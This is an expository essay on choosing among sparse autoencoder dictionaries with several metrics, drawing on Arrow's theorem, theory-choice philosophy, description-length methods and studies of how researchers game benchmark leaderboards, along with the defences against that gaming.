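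Okasha noticed that Kuhn's problem has the same form as Arrow's, with the criteria as voters and the theories as candidates. Kuhn believed there were many acceptable algorithms, but if the conditions of Arrow's theorem are reasonable for theories, there are none. Both problems come up in the debate about SAE benchmarks. Karvonen and colleagues make Kuhn's objection that any weights would be arbitrary. Zhang and Hardt found reversals when they added weaker models, which is the kind of defect that Arrow's theorem predicts.

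One possible reply is that scientists usually choose between two theories, while the theorem applies only to three or more, but Okasha gives examples with more than two, such as rival climate models. Another is to let fit to the data decide and use simplicity only to break ties. But real data contain noise, so the theory with the best fit may be partly fitting the noise. Ranking dictionaries by fidelity, with sparsity as the tie-breaker, has a similar weakness, since latents that mix several features can give a better reconstruction.

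Okasha prefers Sen's escape, and shows that two established methods already use it. A Bayesian ranks theories by multiplying the prior probability of theory $T$, which is its plausibility before the evidence $E$, by its likelihood, which is how probable it makes the evidence:

$$P(T) \times P(E \mid T).$$

The Akaike criterion, which statisticians use to choose between curves fitted to noisy data, subtracts the number of adjustable parameters $k$ from the logarithm of the likelihood. If the best straight line has a log-likelihood of −52 and two parameters, it scores −54. A parabola with a log-likelihood of −51.5 and three parameters scores −54.5, so the criterion favors the line. Both the Akaike criterion and the Bayesian rule use the sizes of the numbers and compare them across criteria. Okasha also proves that the limited range of probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1, isn't what lets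 the Bayesian rule avoid Arrow's theorem. The theorem would still apply to a rule that used only the order of the probabilities. The same reasoning applies to SAE scores between 0 and 1.

These methods also have a reason for their exchange rate. Bayesians multiply prior by likelihood because the product is proportional to the probability of the theory given the evidence. The Akaike penalty estimates how much each extra parameter inflates the measured fit. In both cases the two criteria combine into one quantity that the scientist wants to know. No such quantity is known for the five metrics in the invented example. Okasha accepts that many other rules would satisfy Arrow's conditions equally well, so someone who avoids Arrow's impossibility result this way may end up with Kuhn's problem.

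### Criteria that can rank rivals in only a few ways

Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, argues that Arrow's theorem doesn't threaten theory choice, because criteria such as simplicity and fit can't produce every possible combination of rankings. New evidence can't change which of two theories is simpler, since that depends only on the theories. Fit does depend on the evidence, but some rankings by fit are still impossible. A straight line is a special case of a parabola, so the best parabola always fits the data at least as well as the best line.

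He illustrates this with a small model in which a theory is a set of possible worlds. With seven theories and two criteria, unrestricted domain would require a rule to handle 47,293² (over two billion) profiles. At most 511 of these can occur in his model.

SAE metrics have similar constraints. Dictionary size is fixed, like the number of parameters in a curve. A dictionary that contains every direction of a smaller one can reconstruct at least as well with the same number of active latents, as long as the encoder chooses them optimally. Even scores that depend on the test data, such as L0, should vary little for a finished dictionary. Like Hurley's objection to unrestricted domain, these constraints help a lab choosing among finished dictionaries more than they help a leaderboard.

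Morreau proves that a related impossibility can appear even when the scores are fixed. He calls a rule neutral if it treats two pairs of candidates alike whenever the criteria split the same way on both. He calls a set of profiles rich if every way the criteria could order three candidates occurs for some three of them, though the three may differ each time. Any neutral rule for a rich set of profiles that respects unanimity has a dictator.

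A leaderboard shouldn't treat dictionaries differently because of their names, so neutrality is a natural requirement. A big leaderboard could also be rich, meaning that every pattern of orderings occurs somewhere in it. Five metrics can order three dictionaries without ties in 6⁵ = 7,776 ways, or 1,296 if it doesn't matter which dictionary takes which role, and a suite of 200 dictionaries contains about 1.3 million trios. (Morreau's definition also requires patterns with ties, but his proof works without them if no two scores are equal.) Strong correlations between metrics may rule out some patterns, and one could check this on SAEBench's published scores. If every pattern occurs, any rule that uses only how the metrics order each pair will fail on that one table.

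*On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality* (Okasha, 2015) replies to Morreau that fixed criteria make unrestricted domain inappropriate but don't remove the threat of impossibility, because many smaller sets of profiles also lead to one. Okasha didn't know whether this happens with two criteria when one is fixed and the other can rank the theories in any way. John Weymark had given him a partial answer for criteria that never produce ties. An acceptable rule then exists, but among any three theories, the order of at least one pair depends on a single criterion.

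Such a rule is easy to construct for dictionaries. Suppose three of them always rank A, B, C by sparsity but can rank in any order by fidelity. The rule "put C last, and order A and B by fidelity" satisfies unanimity and independence, and neither metric is a dictator. But it is a poor rule, because C stays last however well it reconstructs. Limiting the profiles to avoid Arrow's theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a useful rule.

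### Missing comparisons

Stegenga (2015), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, accepts that Arrow's theorem threatens theory choice and doubts that Sen's way around it is available in most of science. Counting parameters measures the simplicity of a fitted curve, but there were no parameters to count when biologists in the 1940s debated whether genes were made of protein or DNA. Fruitfulness can at best be used to rank theories. If one criterion gives numbers and another only a ranking, Stegenga argues, the obvious way to compare them is to reduce the numbers to a ranking too, and then Arrow's impossibility result applies again.

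This objection may still apply to SAEs, even though every metric is a number, because users care about the quality the number stands for. A rise in the judge's accuracy from 0.82 to 0.84 is as large as a rise from 0.84 to 0.86, but the metric can't show whether the two rises improve a person's understanding of the latents by the same amount. The explanation score may therefore give only an ordering of that quality, even though the score itself is an exact proportion.

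Stegenga also argues that the measure of fit is a convention. Statisticians usually add up squared errors, but they could add up fourth powers, and the choice can change the order as well as the scale. If one reconstruction misses four entries by 2 each and another misses only one entry, by 3, the second is better by the sum of squares (9 against 16), but the first is better by the sum of fourth powers (64 against 81). For dictionaries, loss recovered has an advantage over both sums because it measures how the errors affect the model's predictions.

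Okasha's reply is that the criteria don't need to share a scale. If each has a natural zero and no negative values, its unit can be arbitrary and percentage changes are still comparable, which is enough to escape the theorem. L0 qualifies, and so does the share of the loss that the SAE fails to recover. Multiplying them gives a ranking that doesn't depend on the unit of either. Lower is better:

| | A | B | C | D |
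|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
| Loss not recovered | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Product | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 3.0 |

This order (B, C, A, D) gives halving L0 the same weight as halving the unrecovered loss. Squaring L0 before multiplying also satisfies Arrow's conditions, but it moves A above C. Raising L0 to about the fourth power moves A above B as well. Multiplying therefore works for these two metrics, but the user still has to choose the exponent. It doesn't extend easily to the explanation score, which has no obvious zero because a judge who always answers "inactive" already gets 0.71.

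Stegenga objects to the Bayesian example because it no longer contains Kuhn's criteria. If simplicity and scope determine a theory's prior probability, someone needs a rule for turning them into a probability, and Arrow's theorem applies to that rule too. The same problem would arise for a proposal to rank dictionaries by how likely each is to be correct, if the existing metrics were the only evidence. Okasha answers that the example shows how Sen's escape works, whatever criteria one starts with.

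The last difficulty is that nobody has a principled list of which criteria should count as voters. Philosophers have proposed many lists, and splitting a vague criterion such as simplicity makes a list longer. Stegenga concedes that this may not matter for the impossibility result, which holds for any list. It matters a lot for choosing a dictionary, since adding two near-copies of the fidelity score was enough to shift the majority from A to B.

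Okasha sees little real disagreement with Stegenga, because both accept that Sen's escape is available only in some cases. Among the SAE metrics, the case for using it is strongest for sparsity and fidelity and weakest for the explanation score.

### Grading in words

Another way to make metrics comparable is to grade results on each one with the same set of verbal verdicts. In *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts*, Gaertner and Wüthrich (2015) have scientists give each theory a verdict on each criterion, and a scoring function turns the verdicts into numbers. This produces a complete and consistent ranking that meets Arrow's conditions, restated for numerical scores.

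Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, also uses shared grades, such as Excellent, Very Good, Good, Fair and Poor, but objects to turning them into numbers. Giving 10 points for Excellent and 7 for Very Good assumes a distance between the grades that the words don't specify. A single mistaken grade also changes the total. He therefore recommends Majority Judgment, a rule that Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki developed for ranking wines and political candidates, which gives each candidate its median grade. If two candidates tie, the rule compares the grades on either side of the median and works outwards. The candidate with the higher grades wins, or failing that, the one whose grades are closer together.

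Boyer-Kassem tries this on Ptolemy's and Copernicus's theories as an astronomer around 1600 might have graded them. Ptolemy gets Good for accuracy, Good for consistency with the physics of the time and Fair for simplicity. Copernicus gets Good, Bad and Very Good, in the same order. Both medians are Good. Ptolemy wins the tie because his other two grades, Good and Fair, are closer together than Copernicus's Bad and Very Good, but Copernicus wins if simplicity counts double.

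Infinitely many grade-based rules meet Boyer-Kassem's versions of Arrow's conditions. He narrows them down by asking that, when a metric already grades one candidate above another, exaggerating its grades shouldn't help that candidate further. No rule achieves this for every pair of candidates. Majority Judgment is the only one of these rules that achieves it for all polarised pairs, where the higher a metric grades one candidate, the lower it grades the other.

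Here is one way to grade A and B. The cut-offs are invented, and anything below Good is Fair.

| | Excellent | Good | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | up to 50 | up to 75 | Excellent | Good |
| Loss recovered | from 0.99 | from 0.97 | Fair | Excellent |
| Explanation score | from 0.85 | from 0.82 | Excellent | Good |
| Probing | from 0.78 | from 0.75 | Excellent | Good |
| Disentanglement | from 0.70 | from 0.65 | Fair | Excellent |

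A's median is Excellent and B's is Good, so A wins. If Excellent on probing started at 0.77 instead of 0.78, both medians would be Excellent, and B would win the tie because its next grade down is Good while A's is Fair. A change of 0.01 in one cut-off, well within the noise of the probing test, reverses the result.

Grading has a clear advantage over Borda because the grades of A and B don't depend on C and D, provided that the graders don't adjust their standards to the candidates. But the cut-offs still set exchange rates between metrics. The method assumes that Excellent on L0 is as good as Excellent on disentanglement, and someone has to choose cut-offs that make this true. The median also doesn't depend on how bad the low grades are, so A would keep its Excellent even if it recovered none of the loss.

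A team of graders must also choose whether to combine each person's grades across the metrics first, or to combine everyone's grades on each metric first. Boyer-Kassem gives an example with three scientists, three criteria and two theories in which the two orders give opposite rankings. He recommends combining each person's grades first in most cases, because people often interpret a criterion differently. Combining grades by criterion first suits cases where the criteria have explicit shared definitions, and SAE metrics are closer to those cases.

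### Counting bits

Description length, the number of bits needed to send a piece of information, is the best-developed example of a common unit for SAE metrics. The minimum description length (MDL) principle is to choose the explanation that needs the fewest bits. This is closely related to the Bayesian rule of choosing the theory with the highest prior times likelihood, because $-\log_2$ of that product is the sum of two lengths in bits, one for the theory and one for the evidence given the theory.

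Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply this to SAEs. Imagine sending a language model's activations to a friend who has the SAE's decoder. For each token, you send the number of each active latent and how strongly it is active. If $D$ is the number of latents in the dictionary and $B$ is the number of bits for each strength, the message needs at most about

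$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits. The friend also needs the decoder, but you send it only once, so its cost per token becomes negligible with enough data.

Their example is an existing SAE for GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI. The SAE has an L0 of 65 and 25,000 latents, and uses 7 bits per strength. Picking one of 25,000 latents takes 14.6 bits, so each active latent needs 21.6 bits and each token needs 1,405. Sending GPT-2's 768 activation values directly, at 7 bits each, would take 5,376 bits. A dictionary could instead have a separate latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, with just one active at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate that this would take 13,993 bits, but they multiply the two terms in the bracket. Adding them, as the formula does, gives about 2,006. Either way, the ordinary SAE takes the fewest bits of the three, although it is the only one that loses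 information, explaining 93% of the variance.

The formula determines how much sparser an SAE must be to offset a greater width. Doubling the number of latents adds one bit per active latent. For the GPT-2 SAE, this lowers the total number of bits only if L0 falls from 65 to 62 or lower. A sparsity-fidelity plot doesn't include these extra bits.

To choose an SAE, Ayonrinde and colleagues fix the largest acceptable reconstruction error, train many SAEs that stay within it, round the activation strengths as coarsely as the limit allows, and pick the SAE with the shortest description. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, they limited the mean squared error to 0.015. The shortest description came at an intermediate sparsity and width, where the latents looked like pen strokes that several digits share. Narrower dictionaries with a higher L0 had latents for small fragments of digits,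 while wider and sparser ones had latents that resembled whole digits from the data. This result is encouraging, but stroke-like latents are easy to recognise in images, and a language model has no equally obvious right answer to check against.

Description length can also discourage unnecessary feature splitting. Suppose two concepts each occur on 10% of tokens. A dictionary can have one latent for each, or three latents: one for each concept alone and one for both together. The three-latent version always has a lower L0, because only one latent is active when the concepts coincide. The bits depend on how often that happens. If the concepts are independent, they coincide on 1% of tokens, and two latents cost 0.94 bits per token against 0.95 for three. If they coincide on 8% of tokens, three latents cost only 0.69 bits. (These figures use the entropy of each latent, which is the shortest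 average message saying whether it is active.)

### Pricing the remaining error

Ayonrinde and colleagues only require reconstruction error to stay under a limit, so reducing it further does not improve an SAE's score. If all four invented dictionaries have 16,384 latents and 7-bit strengths, each active latent takes 21 bits, so the method ranks the dictionaries that meet the limit by L0 alone.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, count the error as well. They developed block-sparse featurizers, which resemble SAEs but use blocks of a few directions instead of single ones. A block can represent a concept that varies in several ways, such as the angle of a curve, which an SAE tends to split among many latents. Comparing the two designs by reconstruction alone would be uninformative, because it always improves with more blocks, more active blocks and larger blocks.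 They therefore compare the number of bits needed to send an activation $x$ with a given error $\delta$:

$$L_\delta(x) = \log_2\binom{G}{k} + L_\delta(z) + L_\delta(r) + \tfrac{1}{N} L(D).$$

The first term is the description length of the choice of which $k$ of the $G$ blocks are active. The others are the description lengths of the values $z$ inside those blocks, the remaining error $r$, and the dictionary $D$, with the dictionary's length divided among the $N$ tokens on which it is used. An SAE is the special case with one direction per block.

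Blocks make the first term much smaller. Identifying 16 active blocks out of 8,192, with three directions each, takes about 164 bits. An SAE with the same 48 active directions out of 24,576 would need about 497 bits, because each direction has to be identified separately. Larger blocks also leave less error to send, but they need more values per active block, so beyond some size, making them larger no longer helps.

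Fel and colleagues chose the error $\delta$ by experiment. They gradually degraded the activations of DINOv3, a vision model from Meta, and measured how well a simple classifier could still use them. Performance on image classification and segmentation (labelling the regions of an image) hardly dropped until only about 80% of the variance remained, while depth estimation required about 90%. Their trade-off between sparsity and fidelity is therefore based on specific tasks, which is a better justification than most composite indices have.

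Fel and colleagues then trained 288 featurizers of three designs and a range of sizes. At the 80% level, the design whose directions within a block are at right angles described the activations in fewer bits than an SAE at every width and sparsity tested. Its best block size was two to four directions. For a second design, the best size was one to three, so an ordinary SAE, which has a block size of one, sometimes needed the fewest bits. They warn that the differences near the best size are small, and trust the direction of the effect more than any particular number.

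Charging for the error lets B earn credit for its better reconstruction. Suppose that A explains 75% of the variance in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 activation values and B explains 85%, and that the unexplained part is spread evenly over them. By a standard formula for compressing normally distributed data, which Fel and colleagues also use, sending a value with variance $\sigma^2$ and error $\delta$ takes $\tfrac12\log_2(\sigma^2/\delta)$ bits, or none if the variance is already below $\delta$. At 21 bits per active latent, the totals per token are as follows:

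| Tolerated error | | Active latents | Remaining error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the variance | A | 840 | 1,523 | 2,363 |
| | B | 1,260 | 674 | 1,934 |
| 20% of the variance | A | 840 | 371 | 1,211 |
| | B | 1,260 | 0 | 1,260 |

B ranks above A if the tolerated error is 10%, but below A if it is 20%. Fel and colleagues found these levels for depth estimation and classification, respectively. Using bits puts sparsity and fidelity on one scale, but the ranking still depends on the task.

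### What the bits depend on

The bit count also depends on how one encodes the message. Ayonrinde and colleagues' formula lists the active latents one by one, although their order doesn't matter. Encoding them as a set, as Fel and colleagues do, shortens the GPT-2 SAE's message from 1,405 bits to about 1,100. Fel and colleagues also replace the error formula with a smoother version, $\tfrac12\log_2(1+\sigma^2/\delta)$, to avoid sudden jumps. The smoother version shrinks A's lead over B at the 20% level from 49 bits to 2.

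Whether description length favours absorption can depend on the code. Suppose a tenth of all tokens start with S and 2% are the word "short". With absorption, the general S latent is off for that word. In an ordinary SAE with the simple code, which sends the two latents separately, they take 0.544 bits per token with absorption and 0.610 without, so description length favours absorption. If the sender instead mentions the "short" latent only when the S latent is active, the version without absorption takes 0.541 bits, slightly less than the version with it. Ayonrinde and colleagues use this argument, with animals and birds as the example, to recommend SAEs with a built-in hierarchy.

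Like sparsity-fidelity curves, description length can rank a wrong dictionary above the correct one. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data, the SAE with mixed features had the same width and L0 as the correct dictionary but less error, so at equal precision it has the shorter description. Comparing dictionaries across different L0 values might still identify the correct one, because at the true L0 of 11 the correct dictionary leaves almost no error to encode. This would be easy to test on the same data.

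The bit count leaves out most of the metrics in the invented example. A message can be short but impossible to read, like a compressed file. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a separate requirement that a person can understand each latent without knowing which others are active. A standard decoder meets this requirement by design because it adds up the latents' directions, so the requirement can't distinguish one ordinary SAE from another. Fel and colleagues also tested usefulness separately, by checking how well a single block identifies an object class in images. The blocks did better than an SAE's latents at every sparsity, which agrees with the bit counts but doesn't follow from them.

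The explanation score could also be expressed in bits. A description of a latent helps someone guess which passages activate it, which shortens the message needed to identify them. With 4 active passages out of 14, that message takes 0.86 bits per passage without a description. If a judge using the description has an accuracy of 0.86, the description saves at least 0.28 of those bits, and at an accuracy of 0.84 it saves at least 0.23. A's lead over B on the explanation score is therefore roughly 0.05 bits per passage. Loss recovered can be converted too, and with the losses of 2.0 and 12.0 used earlier, B's lead of 0.04 equals about 0.58 bits per token.

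But these bits belong to different messages, one encoding when a latent is active and the other encoding which word comes next. A bit saved on one makes up for an extra bit on the other only if someone needs to send both. The evaluator also chooses the proportion of active passages in the test. Sparsity and the remaining error can share a unit because both are parts of a single message about the same activation.

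## How easily each kind of ranking can be gamed

Researchers build new dictionaries knowing how others will rank them, so the choice of ranking rule affects what they build. Karvonen and colleagues note that work on new architectures has often treated interpretability results as secondary to the sparsity-fidelity curve. A designer can also seek a high rank directly by tuning a dictionary to the test data or by entering extra candidates that change the order of the others. The effort this takes depends on the rule.

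### Training on the test as bribery

In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) treat a benchmark's tasks as voters and its models as candidates, as Zhang and Hardt do. A developer who trains a model on a task's test data moves that model up in the task's ranking and leaves the order of the other models unchanged. Election theorists call this shift bribery, because it is like paying a voter to move one candidate up. The bribe's price is all-or-nothing, since training on a dataset takes the same effort whether the model climbs one place or goes to the top.

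The analysis assumes that training on a task always puts the target model first on it and never hurts the model elsewhere. The robustness of a rule, for a given target, is then the smallest number of tasks the developer must train on to put the target first overall, with ties for first place allowed. With $m$ tasks, it works out as follows:

- **Mean:** Let $G_t$ be the most that training on task $t$ can add to the target's score, and $\Delta$ the leader's advantage in mean score. The developer takes the tasks with the largest $G_t$ until the gains add up to $m\Delta$.
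- **Median:** Let $\tau$ be the highest median score of any rival. The target needs a score of at least $\tau$ on $\lceil m/2 \rceil$ tasks (half of them, rounded up). If it already has that on $N$ tasks, the developer needs $\lceil m/2 \rceil - N$ more.
- **Mean win rate:** Let $w(R)$ be the share of models that rival $R$ matches or beats, averaged over tasks, and $w_0$ the same figure for the target. Training on task $t$ closes the gap to $R$ by $q_t(R)$, which is the rise in the target's win rate on that task plus the fall in $R$'s. For every rival, the chosen tasks $S$ must satisfy

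$$\sum_{t \in S} q_t(R) \ge m\,[w(R) - w_0].$$

- **Pairwise majority:** The target must match or beat every rival on at least $\lceil m/2 \rceil$ tasks. If $R$ beats it on $\ell(R)$ tasks, the developer must train on at least $\lceil m/2 \rceil - (m - \ell(R))$ of those, for every rival.

Gaming a ranking based on the mean or the median takes only sorting and counting. The other two rules are harder to game because a task that helps a method against one rival may not help it against another.

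### A small instance

Suppose the designer of D, the weakest of the four invented dictionaries, wants it to rank first. On the fixed scales used earlier, with loss recovered and disentanglement both starting at 0, the totals over five metrics are 3.42 for A, 3.39 for B, 3.06 for C and 2.85 for D.

Under the average, D has to gain 0.57. Raising one metric to the top of its scale would add 0.74 for probing, 0.69 for the explanation score, 0.44 for L0, 0.24 for disentanglement and 0.03 for loss recovered. Raising probing alone is enough, so the robustness is 1.

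B has the highest median among D's rivals, at 0.78. D needs three scores at that level but has only one (loss recovered), so it would have to raise two more.

Mean win rate gives the same order as Borda, where B leads D by 12 points to 3. Moving D to first on sparsity or the explanation score gives D three points and takes one from B, which closes the gap by 4. Doing so on any other metric closes it by 3. Two metrics can close at most 8 of the 9 points, so D would have to be moved to first on at least three to overtake B.

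Under pairwise majority, D initially beats B on none of the metrics and needs to beat it on three. Any three will do, because they also give D a majority over A and C.

The average looks weakest here partly because of the generous assumption that tuning can raise a metric's score to 1. D would need a probing accuracy of about 0.94 to win the average, while it now scores 0.74 and the best rival scores 0.78. If tuning only lifts D just past the best rival on each metric, gaming the average also requires tuning three metrics. Gordienko and colleagues make the same assumption in their experiments, where they set the score on every trained task to 1, but they acknowledge that leaked data may help less in practice and may harm other tasks.

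### A hard problem that gives little protection

Gordienko and colleagues prove that finding the set of tasks that requires the least training is NP-hard under Borda, and so also under mean win rate when no models tie on a task. The proof turns any shift-bribery election into a benchmark. Each voter becomes a task, and the $n$ candidates get scores of $(n-1)/n$, $(n-2)/n$ and so on down to 0, in that voter's order. Training on a task raises the target's score on it to 1, which puts the target first, as the bribe does. A fast method that worked on every benchmark would therefore also solve shift bribery, which is already known to be NP-hard under Borda.

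NP-hardness protects a leaderboard very little, because it concerns the worst cases as the problem grows, while a benchmark has a few dozen tasks. With 24 tasks, there are under 17 million possible sets, and a computer can check them all. A developer also doesn't need the set that takes the least effort. When all tasks take equal effort, a known fast algorithm finds a set with at most 1.5 times the minimum number of tasks, plus one. Gordienko and colleagues solved the problem exactly for thousands of models, and their whole analysis took under two hours on a laptop.

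### Results on real leaderboards

They computed each model's robustness on two benchmarks. The first was MMLU, which has 57 subjects, with 22 models from HELM. The second was BIG-Bench Hard, which has 24 reasoning tasks, with 4,507 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. The table gives the number of tasks needed for the median model.

| | Mean | Median | Pairwise majority | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
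| MMLU, all models | 16 | 23 | 29 | 44.5 |
| MMLU, top quarter by mean score | 6.5 | 9.5 | 18 | 21 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, all models | 13 | 12 | 12 | 22 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, top quarter by mean score | 9 | 10 | 12 | 18 |

Mean win rate is the hardest rule to game in every row. Suppose the leader matches or beats 90% of the field on average, and the target matches or beats 50% of it on each of 24 tasks. The target trails by 0.4 per task, or 9.6 in total. Training on a task can raise its win rate there by at most 0.5, so the developer needs to train on about 20 tasks. Under pairwise majority, training on half the tasks is always enough. The figures of 29 and 12 equal that maximum, so the typical model does need to train on half the tasks, but this is still far fewer than mean win rate requires.

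The top-quarter rows matter more because the developers of those models have the most to gain. In those rows, the advantage of mean win rate over pairwise majority on MMLU shrinks to three subjects. Training on five subjects or fewer could put three of the 22 models first under the mean, but only the model already in first place under mean win rate or pairwise majority.

### Adding candidates

These figures assume a fixed list of candidates, so they don't show the main weakness of mean win rate, which is that adding candidates can change the ranking. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) studied LMArena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The site uses these votes to give each model a strength score, with a method that implicitly ranks by Borda count. In a dataset of 55 models, the researchers added ten copies of whichever existing model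 most helped the one they were trying to promote. This usually raised the promoted model by one to seven places, but one model rose from 19th to 4th.

The best model to copy is one that loses to the target but beats the target's rival, as C and D do to help B in the invented example. Adding copies can't change the pairwise majority result between any two given candidates, though extra candidates can still create a cycle. HELM's designers first adopted mean win rate because their metrics had different scales. They switched to mean scores for a newer leaderboard in 2025, partly because the win rate depended on which models were included.

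Submitting near-copies of a model can help its developer even without this effect. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that when votes are noisy, each copy gives the developer another chance at a high score, because the developer benefits from whichever copy happens to score best. Private testing helps in a similar way. In simulations reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points on LMArena's scale.

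SAE scores are noisy enough for the same trick to work. B trails A by 0.01 on probing, and Chanin measured a standard deviation of 0.009 for that test. If B's designer ran the test with ten random seeds, there would be about a three in four chance that at least one run would beat A's 0.78. Reporting only that run would make B the majority winner.

### What a dictionary designer could do

Gordienko and colleagues studied language models, so applying their argument to dictionaries is an inference. One difference is that a dictionary designer can often target a metric without training on its test data.

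Probing scores are probably the easiest to game. The 35 tasks in SAEBench's default version are public, so a designer could train a classifier for each one and write its direction into a dictionary of 65,000 latents. The best single latent for each task might then do nearly as well as the full classifier, while the other metrics would hardly change, because over 99.9% of the dictionary would be the same. The explanation score uses 1,000 latents, which if chosen at random would include one of the planted latents only about half the time. SCR and TPP use two datasets each, so they may be open to similar tuning.

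A loss term aimed at one metric is a more ordinary case, and the improvement can be real. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs in the usual way, then continued for 25 million tokens (5% of the training tokens) with an added penalty for changing the language model's predictions. This cut the rise in prediction loss caused by the SAE by 20 to 50%. ReLU SAEs also improved on probing and RAVEL but got worse on SCR, while TopK SAEs improved on SCR and TPP but got worse on RAVEL and unlearning. SAEs trained with the penalty throughout reached similar fidelity but scored notably lower on RAVEL, absorption, TPP and SCR.

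Suppose A's designer used this method and halved the unrecovered loss, from 0.05 to 0.025. A's average over the five metrics would rise by 0.005 if the loss-recovered scale starts at 0, or by 0.05 if it starts at 0.9. In a vote, A would overtake D on that metric but not B or C, so it would gain one Borda point but no new pairwise majority.

Voting can reward tiny gains arbitrarily. In Chanin's synthetic test, probing accuracy with 16 latents was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, though their true quality varied widely. The remaining differences would barely change an average, but a lead of 0.001 would earn a full vote under a voting rule.

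| Rule | What pays for a designer |
|---|---|
| Average on fixed scales | A large gain on whichever metric has the most room |
| Average after min-max scaling | The same, plus adding candidates that change the ranges |
| Borda or mean win rate | Overtaking many candidates by any margin, or adding candidates that rank just behind one's own |
| Pairwise majority | Narrow wins over the strongest rivals, up to half the metrics |
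| Pareto front | One narrow win on one metric |

Tuning D's probing score to 0.94 would give D the highest average, but D would still lose to B by 4 metrics to 1 under pairwise majority. Majority voting is therefore harder than averaging to game with one extreme score, but easier to game with several negligible leads. Treating differences within the noise as ties removes many of those leads.

Optimizing for a score can also do damage that is hard to undo. Training an SAE at too low an L0 makes it mix features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started training this way and gradually raised L0 to the correct value, many latents stayed wrong. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) argues that a common benchmark can steer competing developers to invest in the same capabilities, so a shared ranking may spread such mistakes.

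### Defences and their costs

A benchmark can hold some metrics out of the ranking and use them only as a check. A dictionary that leads on the ranked metrics but does badly on the held-out ones should be examined more closely. This check is weak for SAEs because their metrics conflict even when nobody is gaming them, so Karvonen's mixed results would look suspicious. The ranking also loses the information in the held-out metrics, and designers will optimize for those metrics too once they know that readers consult them.

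Benchmark organisers can keep the test items private. *M-GATE* (2026) does this for a multilingual language test, but publishes its method, results and some example items. Keeping items private would stop a designer from planting latents for known probing tasks, but not from adding a loss term for fidelity, which works on any text. It also prevents outsiders from checking the scores. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) warns that private benchmarks shift authority to the curator, who alone controls access, updates and scoring.

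In *LLM Olympiad*, Cruz and Aji (2026) propose keeping the tasks secret until developers have submitted their final models, then running every model through the same code and publishing everything. They cite a test in which the accuracy of some model families fell by up to 13% on new school mathematics problems written to resemble a popular public set. Their proposal requires new tasks for every round, written by people who don't compete in it. For probing, new labelled concepts should be fairly easy to produce. Using many more datasets, such as the 113 in sae-probes, also makes it harder to tune a method to the benchmark, but takes more computation.

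**Limits on entries.** A fixed reference panel stops designers from gaining by adding weak candidates, though someone has to choose the panel. To discourage near-copies, Hays and colleagues ask each developer to rank their own models in advance. If the votes contradict that ranking, all the models involved get the lowest of their scores, so a copy that scores well by chance brings almost no benefit. An SAE designer could similarly name one training run as the entry before seeing its scores, but this relies on designers being honest about how many runs they tried.

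Publishing the full score table lets readers apply their own rule and notice a lopsided candidate, such as a version of D with a probing accuracy of 0.94 that is still last on sparsity and the explanation score. It also lets the organisers calculate how robust their own ranking is. But readers have to do more work, and the table gives rivals the numbers they need to find the easiest set of metrics to tune.
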